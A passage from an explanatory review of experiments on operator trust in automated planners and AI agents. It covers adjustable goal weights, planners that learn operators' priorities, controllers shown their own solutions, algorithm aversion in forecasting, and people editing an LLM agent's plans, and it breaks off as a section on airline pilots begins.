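Most participants (87%) thought the planner was fast enough. They complained mostly about particular decisions and the lack of reasons for them. Clare recommends that the planner show operators why it can't assign a task, for example because no vehicle has enough fuel. The priorities panel let operators see how changing the weights altered the plan, but it couldn't show them these reasons.

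### How much weight the ratings can bear

Clare counts about 36 statistical tests in the thesis and notes that about two would probably look significant by chance. Requiring a p-value below 0.0014 instead of 0.05 guards against this. By that standard, the free-combination group still rated its confidence and performance significantly higher than the fixed group did. Its ratings are no longer significantly higher than the one-priority group's, and none of the differences in situation awareness are significant.

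Even the remaining results may look stronger than they are. Each person completed two missions, but the tests comparing ratings across the three groups treat the 60 missions as if they came from 60 people. Someone who feels confident after one mission will probably feel confident after the other, so a second rating from the same person adds less information than a rating from a new participant would.

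The size of this problem depends on how similar each person's two results were. In the worst case, everyone gave the same result twice and the experiment really had only 30 independent results. A rough recalculation on that assumption gives these p-values for the comparison of all three groups:

| Measure | Counting 60 missions | Worst case, counting 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Own performance | Below 0.001 | 0.02 |
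| Confidence | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Relabelling unknown targets | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Answering chat questions | 0.046 | 0.22 |

The right values probably lie between the two columns. The ratings of performance and confidence hold up fairly well on their own, but neither would pass the stricter test for 36 comparisons in the worst case. The evidence that adjustable weights improve situation awareness is weaker.

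Another limitation is that each person used only one version of the planner. Participants therefore couldn't guess which version the researchers hoped they would prefer, but if one person rated their confidence 4 and another 3, the difference may partly reflect how they use the scale. Clare recommends a further experiment where everyone tries all the versions.

The groups differed in the formula their planners used as well as in whether they could state goals. The fixed planner used the original formula, while the adjustable planners used the five new quantities. Clare and colleagues had chosen these quantities because they matched the measures they would use to judge the operators. Participants in the adjustable groups may therefore have done well on some measures because their formula was more suitable. A fourth group, using the new formula with weights chosen by the designers, would have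 helped to separate the two effects.

For the same reason, the experiment can't distinguish between the four explanations for why stating goals might build trust. It also doesn't show whether people with adjustable planners relied on them more, because Clare and colleagues did not compare how many of the proposed schedules each group accepted. A higher acceptance rate wouldn't necessarily have been better, since accepting every schedule on this test bed led to poor coverage.

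### Later work on adjustable planners

Flights with real vehicles test an adjustable planner under conditions missing from the simulation. The simulated sensors, for example, never missed a target or raised a false alarm. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) discusses operators' changes to the objective function together with results from outdoor flights in an uncertain environment with vehicle failures. In these conditions, an operator has more reasons to change the weights, but also finds it harder to tell whether a disappointing result comes from the weights or from something else.

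NASA researchers later gave operators more influence over a planner as part of a larger redesign. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues had participants monitor flights from a ground station with and without features meant to make the automation work more like a teammate. Participants preferred the station with the features. According to *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, the features covered two-way communication, transparency and an interface directed by the operator, and the researchers built them into a program that recommends flight plans. Since participants got all the features together, their preference may have had little to do with telling the planner their goals. The preference is also only indirect evidence of trust in the planner.

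Other research lets people edit the plan itself instead of adjusting weights. Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation*, found that people judged a vehicle-routing system more accurately when they could modify its solutions. This result concerns how well calibrated people's trust was, which neither Forest's ratings nor Clare's could show.

Operators may also find it easier to point to important places than to set weights. Ray, Pandey and Ahmed's *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* presents an interface for search-and-rescue drones that lets people direct the planner towards key locations with very little input. The software uses this input to estimate how much the operator values searching different parts of the map. This avoids one difficulty in Clare's experiment, where "area coverage" treated the search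 as a single quantity and operators had to create separate tasks to show where it mattered. But the operator doesn't set the values directly, so they have to trust the software's estimate of them as well as the plan.

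## Does trust rise when the planner learns the operator's priorities by itself?

A planner can learn and adopt an operator's priorities from the advice the operator accepts and rejects, without sliders or instructions. The operator then gets better-matched plans without having had a say in them, so an experiment can test the effect of goal alignment alone. Bhat, Shi and their co-authors ran such an experiment using the building-search task described earlier, in which trust grows with each success and shrinks with each failure.

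### A search in which health competes with time

Participants have to search 40 buildings quickly while keeping a soldier healthy. At each building, a drone reports the chance that a gunman is inside, and the planner then advises them to go straight in or wait for the armoured robot. The planner also has extra information about the buildings. After each building, the mission clock stops while participants rate their trust in the advice.

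The researchers left participants to decide how much each goal mattered. In the model, each person's cost is a weighted sum of the health and time lost, with weights that add up to 1. As before, advice succeeds or fails by the participant's own weights. Suppose there is a gunman inside, and that an injury and the wait each cost 10 units before weighting, as in the researchers' simulations:

| Whose weights | Cost of going straight in | Cost of waiting |
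|---|---|---|
| Planner (0.4 on health) | 4 | 6 |
| Participant (0.8 on health) | 8 | 2 |

The planner recommends going straight in, which is right by its own weights but a failure by the participant's, so the participant's trust falls. This planner would have given the same advice even if it had known about the gunman.

### Working out priorities from choices

The planner estimates the participant's weights with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers people's priorities from their choices. It starts with a probability for each possible health weight and revises them after every choice. Each revision uses the acceptance formula given earlier and relies on the assumption that people who choose for themselves usually pick the better option by their own weights.

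In a simplified example, health matters either much or little to the participant, and the planner considers both equally likely. It recommends going straight in. Someone who cares much about health would have done that unprompted with a probability of 0.2, and someone who cares little with a probability of 0.7. The participant's trust is 0.6, and they reject the advice. The probability of a rejection is

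(1 − trust) × (1 − probability of choosing the advised action unprompted)

This gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 if health matters much and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 if it matters little. The probability that health matters much is now 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. A second rejection in the same circumstances would raise it to 88%.

The level of trust makes no difference when the participant rejects the advice. With trust of 0.9, the two figures would be 0.08 and 0.03, and the probability that health matters much would still be 73%. Trust does matter when the participant accepts the advice, because they may be accepting it only out of trust. An acceptance would lower the probability that health matters much from 50% to 44% at a trust of 0.6, but only to 49% at 0.9. A planner can therefore learn very little about the priorities of an operator who trusts it and accepts nearly everything.

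The method also treats every rejection as evidence about the operator's priorities. If an operator rejected a route because of fog that was not in the planner's data, the planner would still adjust its weights, and its later plans could get worse.

### Good and poor starting estimates

Each participant completed three missions with three different planners. One planner assumed that the participant shared its weights. Another estimated the participant's weights and used them to predict trust and choices, but still planned with its own weights. The adaptive planner planned with the estimated weights.

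In the first experiment, with 30 students, the planners started with an estimate from earlier participants in the same task, who came from a similar group and mostly put health first. In the second experiment, with 24 students, the planners started with every weight equally likely. These are the averages for the planner that assumed shared weights, called "fixed" here, and the adaptive planner:

| Measure | Good estimate, fixed | Good estimate, adaptive | No estimate, fixed | No estimate, adaptive |
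|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Choices that matched the advice, out of 40 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 28.2 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the planner (1 to 7) | 4.34 | 3.70 | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.2 | 31.1 |
| Performance (0 to 100) | 61.5 | 55.8 | 45.9 | 51.6 |

In both experiments, the planner that estimated the weights but didn't adopt them had about the same trust ratings as the fixed planner. Estimating people's priorities did not build trust unless the planner also acted on them.

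Adapting did not raise trust when the planner started with a good estimate, and participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive planner than on the fixed one. Bhat and Shi suggest that its small adjustments made it seem less predictable. They may be right, but willingness to rely on the planner was the only one of seven measures that differed significantly. If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such difference in about 30% of experiments.

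When the planner had no good estimate of the operator's priorities, adapting raised trust considerably. Participants also felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. Their actual performance did not improve significantly, even though the researchers scored it by the priorities each participant had set on a slider before each mission. For example, someone who put 0.7 on health and finished with 60% health and 20% of the time left would score 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48. The adaptive planner's average was 5.7 points higher than the fixed planner's, but scores varied too much to tell with 24 participants whether the difference was real.

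The adaptive planner had weak competition in the second experiment. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that the planners that didn't adapt also got their weights from the assumption that every health weight was equally likely. Those weights average 0.5, well below what most participants probably wanted. With a weight of 0.5 and the costs in the simulations, waiting for the robot is never better on average, however likely a gunman is.

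The fixed planner with well-chosen weights also earned slightly more trust than the adaptive planner that had to learn them (0.73 versus 0.65). Different people took part in the two experiments, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests designers who know their operators well can get most of the benefit by choosing good weights in advance. Choosing them will be harder for a more varied group than students at one university.

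### More agreement without more reliance

The rise in agreement from 28.2 to 35.6 probably doesn't reflect a large increase in reliance. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) write in a companion chapter, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, that participants made very similar decisions with all three planners. Participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves. The adaptive planner learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway, which would also explain why performance hardly changed.

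Participants may therefore have come to trust the adaptive planner because it agreed with them. Their trust was reasonable in one sense, since the planner's advice was better by their own weights. But the researchers did not report acceptance rates for good and bad advice separately, so the results don't show whether trust was better calibrated.

The evidence also comes from fewer people than the number of publications suggests. The user study in the companion chapter has the same 24 participants and the same averages as the second experiment, so it is not a replication. The 2023 paper reports a similar result from 12 engineering students at the same university while the team was still collecting data, so those 12 may well be among the 24.

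### When a mismatch in goals matters most

The companion chapter also simulates people with different priorities. The researchers gave these simulated people trust patterns from an earlier experiment and paired them with planners that had various health weights. Pairing a cautious person with a risk-taking planner led to very low trust when the chance of a gunman was high, but the mismatch did much less harm when that chance was low.

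The scoring rule helps to explain this. A planner that often recommends going straight in is usually right when most buildings are empty, whatever the person's priorities. It fails a cautious person only where there is a gunman, so it fails more often as the risk rises. In the experiment with 24 people, 23 of the 40 buildings contained gunmen. Adapting might have helped less in a safer town.

Trust in the simulations could also be low when the goals matched perfectly. Suppose the planner and the person both put 0.9 on health, and the chance of a gunman is 20%. Going straight in has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8, while waiting has a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, so both would favour waiting. But four out of five such buildings have no gunman, which makes the wait unnecessary in hindsight. The simulated person judges advice by what happened, not by the odds, so most of this good advice counts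 as a failure.

This follows from how the researchers built the model, and real operators may be more forgiving. An operator who understands the odds might not lose trust in the planner over an unnecessary wait. Still, the example shows how a planner with exactly the right goals could lose an operator's trust, particularly if it guards against rare events.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

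Air traffic controllers decide how to turn or slow aircraft that are on course to pass too close to each other. They can have preferences that are hard to express as weights. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) gives tidy headings and natural-looking manoeuvres as examples, and notes that mathematically sound solutions can reduce trust if they look erratic. Researchers can avoid having to write such preferences down by showing controllers their own earlier solutions as if they were a computer's advice.

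*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an experiment with 16 controllers in Ireland. The title is Westin's term for the match between how a machine appears to solve problems and how its operator solves them. The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand in short simulated scenarios. About two weeks later, they worked through the same scenarios with what they believed was automated advice. Half of the advice repeated the controller's own solution, and the other half a colleague's different but workable one. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the entry and exit points, and controllers reported not recognising their own solutions.

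| | Controller's own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

Controllers also said they agreed more with their own solutions, but they rejected 64 of the 256 (25%). If operators reject even copies of their own decisions that often, they probably wouldn't accept every solution from a planner that had learned their priorities perfectly.

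The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much as the source of the solution. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure did not evaluate the advice fully. A higher acceptance rate can therefore come from a better match or from less checking.

In a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to find out why controllers had rejected their own solutions. Nine trainees accepted 77.8% of the advice that matched their own style and 66.7% of the advice that didn't. With 18 pieces of advice of each type, the difference is only two acceptances, far too few to confirm that matching advice is accepted more often. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 out of 20 pieces of advice of both types, and some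 of them said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

According to the follow-up, one likely reason for the rejections is that controllers are inconsistent. Fourteen controllers solved the same conflict four times, and their consistency depended on what the researchers compared. Some always sent one aircraft behind the other but varied which one they turned. Such a controller might reject an exact copy of an earlier solution but accept another with the same general pattern.

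A later experiment with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden had even less clear results. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues compared three kinds of advice: personal advice, advice that matched the group's preferences, and advice that ignored preferences and optimised the flight paths. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario, but preferred both the personal and the group advice to it in one Swedish scenario.

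The researchers had planned to train a separate machine-learning model for each controller but did not have enough data. Instead, they built the personal advice by hand from six solutions to each conflict. Most controllers had varied their solutions, so the advice may have matched some controllers badly.

One preference that did seem to matter was how far apart a controller likes to keep aircraft. Controllers generally responded better to the optimised advice if their usual distance was closer to the one it used. The researchers suggest letting controllers adjust such a setting while the software optimises the rest. Asking controllers for a preference this simple would need much less data than inferring it from past solutions.

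### What people do and what they want

A planner can learn operators' priorities from their choices only if those choices show what they want from it. The 2015 follow-up gives a reason to doubt that they do. Seven controllers consistently sent one particular aircraft behind the other, but when the researchers asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody chose that arrangement and four chose the opposite. A planner that copied their behaviour would have given different advice from one that followed their stated preferences, and it isn't obvious which they would have trusted more.

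Drivers show a similar gap. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024) tested the common assumption that people want an automated car to drive as they do. In a simulator, this was true of only some participants. Most preferred a passive style that adapted to other traffic, and participants had trouble identifying their own.

A planner can learn faster by asking people to choose between options that it has picked to reveal their priorities. *CRED* (2026) describes such a method for robots and tests it with 25 people. After six questions about a navigation task, the median correlation between the estimated and true priorities was 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods. This is a compromise between watching people and asking them to set weights, since they answer questions but never have to put a number on a priority.

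### Matching goals without stating them

Bhat and Shi's experiments support the simplest explanation of why stating goals might build trust, which is that the plans get better by the operator's standard. Trust rose when the starting weights were poor and stayed about the same when they were already good, which fits that explanation. Participants had no control over the planner's goals, so the reassurance of having a say can't account for the increase. Being reminded of their priorities can't account for it either, because participants rated these before every mission, whichever planner they were about to use.

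Operators may trust a planner that seems to share their values even if its weights don't match theirs. In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) found that people trusted software agents more when they rated the agents' values as more similar to their own. It is unclear whether perceived similarity causes trust, since people may also see more similarity in an agent they already trust. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) had 17 people label pictures with two robots, one of which described pictures in terms of human values. Participants considered that robot more loyal but did not clearly favor its opinions in their choices.

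Westin warns that advice in the operator's own style can raise trust regardless of how well the system performs. In the 2015 follow-up, Westin and colleagues suggest that new automation could begin with advice that matches the controller's style, then gradually move towards better solutions as trust grows. The warning makes this proposal questionable, because controllers would have learned to trust advice that resembled their own decisions, and that experience would give them little evidence about the quality of advice that doesn't. They might still benefit if the later solutions really are better, but they should at least know that the planner's goals are changing.

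None of these experiments compared a planner that infers priorities with one that receives them from the operator. Bhat and Shi's task would suit such a comparison because participants already stated their priorities on a slider, although the planner learned only from their choices. Some participants could send their slider settings to the planner, while others used a planner that received equally accurate weights without their knowledge. If both groups trusted the planner equally, the benefit would come from the match in goals, and stating them would be only one way to achieve that match.

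## Do people trust a plan more, and more accurately, when they can change it?

An operator who dislikes a plan can change it directly, by moving a stop, dropping a task or correcting a number, without changing the planner's goals. Much of the evidence on how this affects trust and reliance comes from forecasting, where people decide whether to use an algorithm's predictions. A forecast is simpler than a plan, but forecasters and operators both receive useful advice that is sometimes wrong.

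### A little control over a forecast

People often stop using an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it still does better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested a remedy for this form of underreliance. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real American high school students to predict how the student had ranked, from 0 to 100, on a maths test. They could commit in advance to their own forecasts or to those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 points on average. More accurate forecasts earned a larger bonus.

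The researchers varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use it:

| Experiment | Changes allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| | Up to 10 points on each forecast | 76% |
| Online, 816 people | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 points on each forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 5 points on each forecast | 71% |
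| | Up to 2 points on each forecast | 68% |

(A fourth group in the laboratory saw every forecast and could use it as they liked, so they had no choice to make.)

People who could change the forecasts also made smaller errors, mainly because more of them used the model. In a third experiment, average errors were about 24.5 points for people who chose to rely on themselves, 18.2 for those who chose the model alone and 20.3 for those who chose to change its forecasts freely. If these averages applied to everyone, a group in which 32% used a fixed model and the rest relied on themselves would have an average error of about 22.5 points. If 76% used a model they could change freely and the rest relied on themselves, the average would be about 21.3, even though the changes made the model worse. The calculation is rough, since it combines two experiments and people chose their own methods, but it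 shows how letting operators edit a planner can reduce overall error even when their edits make its plans worse, because more of them use it.

The size of the permitted change hardly mattered to participants. With a limit of 2 points, moving every forecast in the right direction would reduce an average error of 17.5 points only to about 15.5. The bonus rose at an average error of 15, so on the figures participants had been given, even perfect adjustments would have earned them nothing extra. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result, but not necessarily more of it.

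Goal alignment can't explain this preference, because the model and the participants had the same goal, an accurate forecast. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of having a say. The effect is also much larger than the effect of sliders on satisfaction with a social media feed, though unlike the feed's users, these participants had to decide whether to give up their say altogether. People showed much the same preference when the advice came from a human. In a further experiment, permission to change forecasts by up to 5 points raised the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

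### From use to trust

Choosing the model shows reliance, but the third experiment came closer to measuring trust. Its 818 participants made ten forecasts with a method the researchers assigned, rated the method, learned how accurate they had been, and then picked a method for ten more forecasts.

People who could change the model's forecasts were more satisfied with their method than people who had to use the forecasts unchanged, but they were not significantly more confident that the method had performed well. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to change the forecasts chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had not. The group that had been able to make changes also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves.

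As in the milk plant, the comparison between trust and self-confidence may have been what mattered. People who tried to improve on the model may have learned how hard that was. People who couldn't change the model's forecasts made none of their own in the first round, so they learned nothing about their ability. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to that group's preference for their own judgement.

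Limiting changes did not make people less satisfied, and it made their forecasts more accurate. In the second round, people who chose to change forecasts by up to 10 points were off by 17.9 points on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to change them freely. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve a forecast when the person has important information that the algorithm lacks, so a limit would be a bad rule for an operator who knows about fog that the planner can't detect.

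### Later tests of the effect

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect on use in a different task, in which 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Of those who could not change the model's predictions, 51.1% chose to use the model, compared with 73.9% of those who could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. Charts showing how the model worked made little difference, with 63.9% choosing it after seeing them and 60.2% without them.

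In this experiment, 68 people were more accurate than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Even so, the group that could change the predictions freely had an average error of 100 bicycles, compared with about 80 for the model.

Other results are weaker. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2023) only partly confirmed the original effect and reported difficulty reproducing it. *Algorithm Aversion Persists* (Kilburn and Jackson, 2025) found that making a decision aid customisable had no significant effect on trust, while prior experience reduced trust. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on many remedies for algorithm aversion, found an average effect of 0.23, which is small by the usual standards.

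*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on whether people make the right changes. It used the same student forecasts with 292 participants, mostly from a technical university in Zurich. Participants chose between a model and another person, rather than between a model and themselves, and knew that the model and the person were equally accurate. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to submit the advice unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. They were also more confident in their final predictions when they could change the advice, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

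People who could change the recommendations were more confident, but their predictions were slightly worse. Their average error was 18.0 points, compared with 17.4 among people who couldn't make changes. They changed 64% of the more accurate recommendations but only 60% of the least accurate quarter, and their changes to the least accurate ones were smaller.

The task partly explains this. The model's largest errors concerned students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and participants saw the same profiles, so they probably misjudged the same students. An operator, by contrast, may be able to see from a schedule that a vehicle is idle or that a route crosses a storm. The experiment shows that letting people correct advice doesn't give them the knowledge to do it well, but it can't show how well they correct advice when they have that knowledge.

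### Editing an AI agent's plan

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) studied multi-step plans in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 347 people online to work with an AI agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, and analysed results from the 248 who remained after exclusions for reasons such as failing attention checks. The agent first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as booking a flight or setting an alarm.

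The researchers assigned people to four groups, which could change only the plan, only its execution, both, or neither. People with control over the plan could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the agent began. People with control over execution saw each action before it happened and could approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and together they deleted 394 steps, added 183 and split 126. Of the 124 who could intervene during execution, 114 did so at least once.

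The initial plan was faulty for three tasks (a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a television repair) and correct for the other three (an alarm, a flight booking and a trip to Japan). In the currency exchange, the user wanted two trades, but the agent put both into one step. Since it could carry out only one action per step, it would make one trade and skip the other. A person could prevent this by splitting the step in two.

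### How the researchers scored calibration

For each task, participants were asked whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, and they answered yes or no. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, using the edited version if the participant had changed it. A participant scored 1 for trusting a plan rated 5 or for distrusting any plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise. The calibration score was the average over the six tasks.

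The four groups scored 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. Since half of the original plans were correct, someone who trusted all six without reading them would have scored 0.50.

That is close to what people did. In the group with no control, participants trusted 87% of the correct plans and 86% of the faulty ones. These are that group's figures for each task, with the trust percentages worked out from the calibration scores:

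| Task | Plan rating | People who trusted the plan | Times the agent did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flight booking | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

The table also shows a weakness in the score, which compares trust with experts' opinion of the written plan, although participants were asked about the outcome. Participants who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated even though the agent completed the payment correctly in 78% of cases, and those who trusted the Japan plan counted as well calibrated even though the agent nearly always chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. But participants look hardly any better calibrated when their trust is compared with outcomes, since it stayed between 79% and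 94% while the agent's success ranged from 0% to 98%.

The researchers scored trust in the execution separately, by comparing it with what the agent had done. The group with no control scored 0.66, while someone who trusted every result would have scored 0.54. People were therefore somewhat better at judging what the agent had done than what it planned to do. Control over the execution did not improve the execution score either.

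### What editing changed

Editing had no significant effect on people's answers to a trust questionnaire. It also didn't improve the calibration of their trust in the plans. Judging by how much scores varied between people, the experiment was probably large enough to rule out an average improvement of more than about 0.04.

On the alarm task, editing made calibration worse. The groups that couldn't edit the plan scored 0.94 and 0.97, and those that could scored 0.80 and 0.90. Calibration may have dropped partly because people damaged a correct plan and still trusted it.

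Editing also lowered the average plan rating slightly, from 3.8 to about 3.65. A plan already rated 5 cannot improve, so this average depends on how many correct plans the researchers included. The faulty plans are more informative. Editing raised the currency plan's rating from 2.0 to about 2.35 and the agent's success rate on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%. It did not improve the credit card plan and made the television repair plan slightly worse. Most people who could edit the currency plan did not fix its fault, even though a tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step.

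Control over execution was more useful. On the trip to Japan, people who could intervene got a correct result in 22% or 23% of cases, compared with 3% to 6% for those who couldn't. Seeing the agent pick the wrong itinerary is easier than predicting that mistake from a correct plan. But across all six tasks, success rates in the four groups ranged only from 47% to 56%, and the differences were not significant.

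He and colleagues think the plans misled people by being orderly and covering most of what the task required. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". People with more experience of automated assistants tended to trust the agent more, and their trust in its execution was slightly less well calibrated.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the paper appeared. Even with plans rated 5, it got about a third of the tasks wrong, often by entering a wrong detail or failing to produce a valid action. Current agents make far fewer mistakes of this kind, so these error rates are a poor guide to their performance. People may well still tend to trust any tidy plan, but with better agents the calibration score would not show it. If an agent's plans are right 95% of the time, someone who trusts them all scores 0.95 without being any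 better at spotting the faulty ones.

### Asking a planner to revise its plan

A person can also ask the planner to try again. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, tested this with 30 people, who judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. Each person saw two plans from each of four planners:

- A conventional search program whose plans were always right.
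- A language model, GPT-4o, whose plans were right half the time.
- The same model with an explanation of whether the plan worked and why.
- The same model with a chance to have it rewrite the plan from one of two points.

The researchers recorded how many of the two plans people judged correctly, and how much they trusted the planner from 1 to 7 at the end of each task:

| Planner | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | Trust at the end |
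|---|---|---|
| Search program | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanation | 1.76 | No significant difference from the plain model |
| Language model with revision | 1.38 | 4.45 |

Trust depended mostly on whether the plans were correct. Explanations improved people's judgements (p = 0.020) without raising trust. However, the explanations stated whether the plan was correct, and people saw them before accepting or rejecting it. With the plain language model, people had to decide before they learned whether the plan was correct. Much of the improvement may therefore come from people repeating what they had just read.

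Being able to revise a plan seemed to raise trust by 0.6 points, only about 0.3 standard deviations, and to make judgements slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. Trust may have been higher because people who asked for a revision got a new plan instead of finding out whether the plan was right. People who used the plain model had just found out whether each plan was right, and half the time it was wrong, so they had more reason to lose trust.

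Chen and colleagues suggest that revision could lead to overtrust, because people may assume that a planner with a second chance will correct itself. This worry is reasonable because the same model writes the new plan, and the user tells it only where to start, not what is wrong. The experiment is too small to confirm it, with only 30 people and two plans per planner. The paper's effect sizes don't help, because they are large even for differences that could easily be due to chance, and the test statistics don't match the p-values.

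### Why did editing lower confidence?

In the four-vehicle experiment, operators who could set any combination of priorities were more confident than those with a fixed planner. But in a study by He and colleagues, people were less confident in the planning when they could edit the plan, and less confident in the execution when they could intervene in it.

Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration in He's experiment, while ticking boxes for priorities did not noticeably add to operators' workload. An operator who ticks a box gets a complete new schedule from the planner, but a person who rewrites step 3 has to check that steps 4 and 5 still make sense and that the agent will understand the new wording. He and colleagues point out that participants had no clear way to know what action a step would lead to. Participants who noticed a missing step after execution had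 started could no longer add it.

Setting priorities also requires different knowledge from editing steps. Operators can hardly be wrong about which goals matter most to them, although their orders may set different priorities. To edit a step, they must judge whether it is correct, which doesn't depend on what they want. Inviting people to edit a plan also suggests that it may contain a mistake, and those who find none may reasonably wonder whether they missed one.

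Differences between the comparison groups may also explain part of the contrast. People with no control over the agent accepted its work, so little happened to lower their confidence. In the four-vehicle simulation, operators with the fixed planner had to keep cancelling attacks that their orders forbade, which could have lowered their confidence.

Confidence does not depend only on whether people change goals or results. Sele and Chugunova's participants became more confident when they could change a result, in this case a forecast. But a forecast is a single number that people can change quickly without breaking anything else. The results fit the idea that control raises confidence when it is easy to use and lowers it when it takes a lot of work, though no experiment here varied the difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

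People became less confident, but their calibration stayed the same, so they had not become suspicious of the faulty plans in particular. If they had, the lower confidence would have been an improvement.

### Changing a goal and changing a step

Whether an operator should change a goal or a step depends on what is wrong with the plan. In the currency exchange, the user had stated the goal clearly and the agent had included both trades in its plan. The fault was in how the agent divided the work into steps, so restating the goal or giving it more weight would not have helped. If a traveller dislikes early flights but never said so, the problem may be an incomplete goal rather than a faulty step. The traveller can replace the flight by hand, but will have to do so again on the next trip unless the agent learns from the correction.

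This difference should affect trust. An operator who corrects the same fault in every schedule has no reason to trust the next one before correcting it. A change to the objective function applies to all later plans, so the operator can see whether the planner improves. It also leaves the planner free to adapt, whereas editing a step, in Miller's terms, gives the planner a plan instead of a goal. But the operator has less control over any particular plan, as the participants who wanted to assign a task to a particular vehicle discovered.

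Giving people control over how an algorithm works doesn't always make them rely on it more. In an online experiment reported in the workshop paper *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, people relied more on a forecasting model when they could choose its training algorithm, but not when they could change its inputs. Letting them control both the process and the forecasts had no further benefit. None of these controls let people say what the forecasts were for, so the experiment doesn't show whether setting a goal would do more than editing a result.

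The tasks in He's study would suit a direct test. One group could edit the agent's steps, a second could edit a short list of goals and limits and have the agent write a new plan from it, and a third could do neither. The researchers could plant faults in both the goals and the steps and see which faults each group noticed.

### Planning together

One participant in He's experiment suggested a different process, "plan, test, observe, back to planning", in which the agent would first try the plan in a simulation and the person would look at the results before deciding what to change. He and colleagues propose something similar, and also suggest showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step of the plan. For the currency exchange, one trade would appear beside a step that described two, and the mismatch would be much easier to notice than a breach of a formatting rule.

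A trial run would let people judge what the agent does instead of what it plans to do, which they did better in the experiment. It would work only where the trial is harmless and realistic. An agent can simulate a currency trade fairly easily, but a simulated search at sea would lack fog unless someone had added it.

The agent could also ask the person a question before it plans. The request in the flight task mentioned an important meeting next Wednesday, then asked for a flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and a return tomorrow night. The researchers counted a plan that followed these instructions as correct. A human assistant would probably have asked about the date first, unless tomorrow was Wednesday. Answering such a question takes a few seconds and tells the agent about the person's goal without requiring the person to inspect any steps.

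A question can help only when the agent has noticed that something is unclear. The currency request was clear, but the agent's tidy plan would have left out one of the trades. An operator used to being asked about every doubtful point might have taken the lack of a question as a sign that the plan was sound.

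## When do operators rely on a planner too much or too little?

In He's experiment, most people who tested an AI agent's plans accepted faulty plans that looked tidy. They were ordinary internet users working on unfamiliar software, but experts can make the same mistake in their own field. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around storms with a computer's help.

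### Pilots and a poor route to San Antonio

The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of the software:

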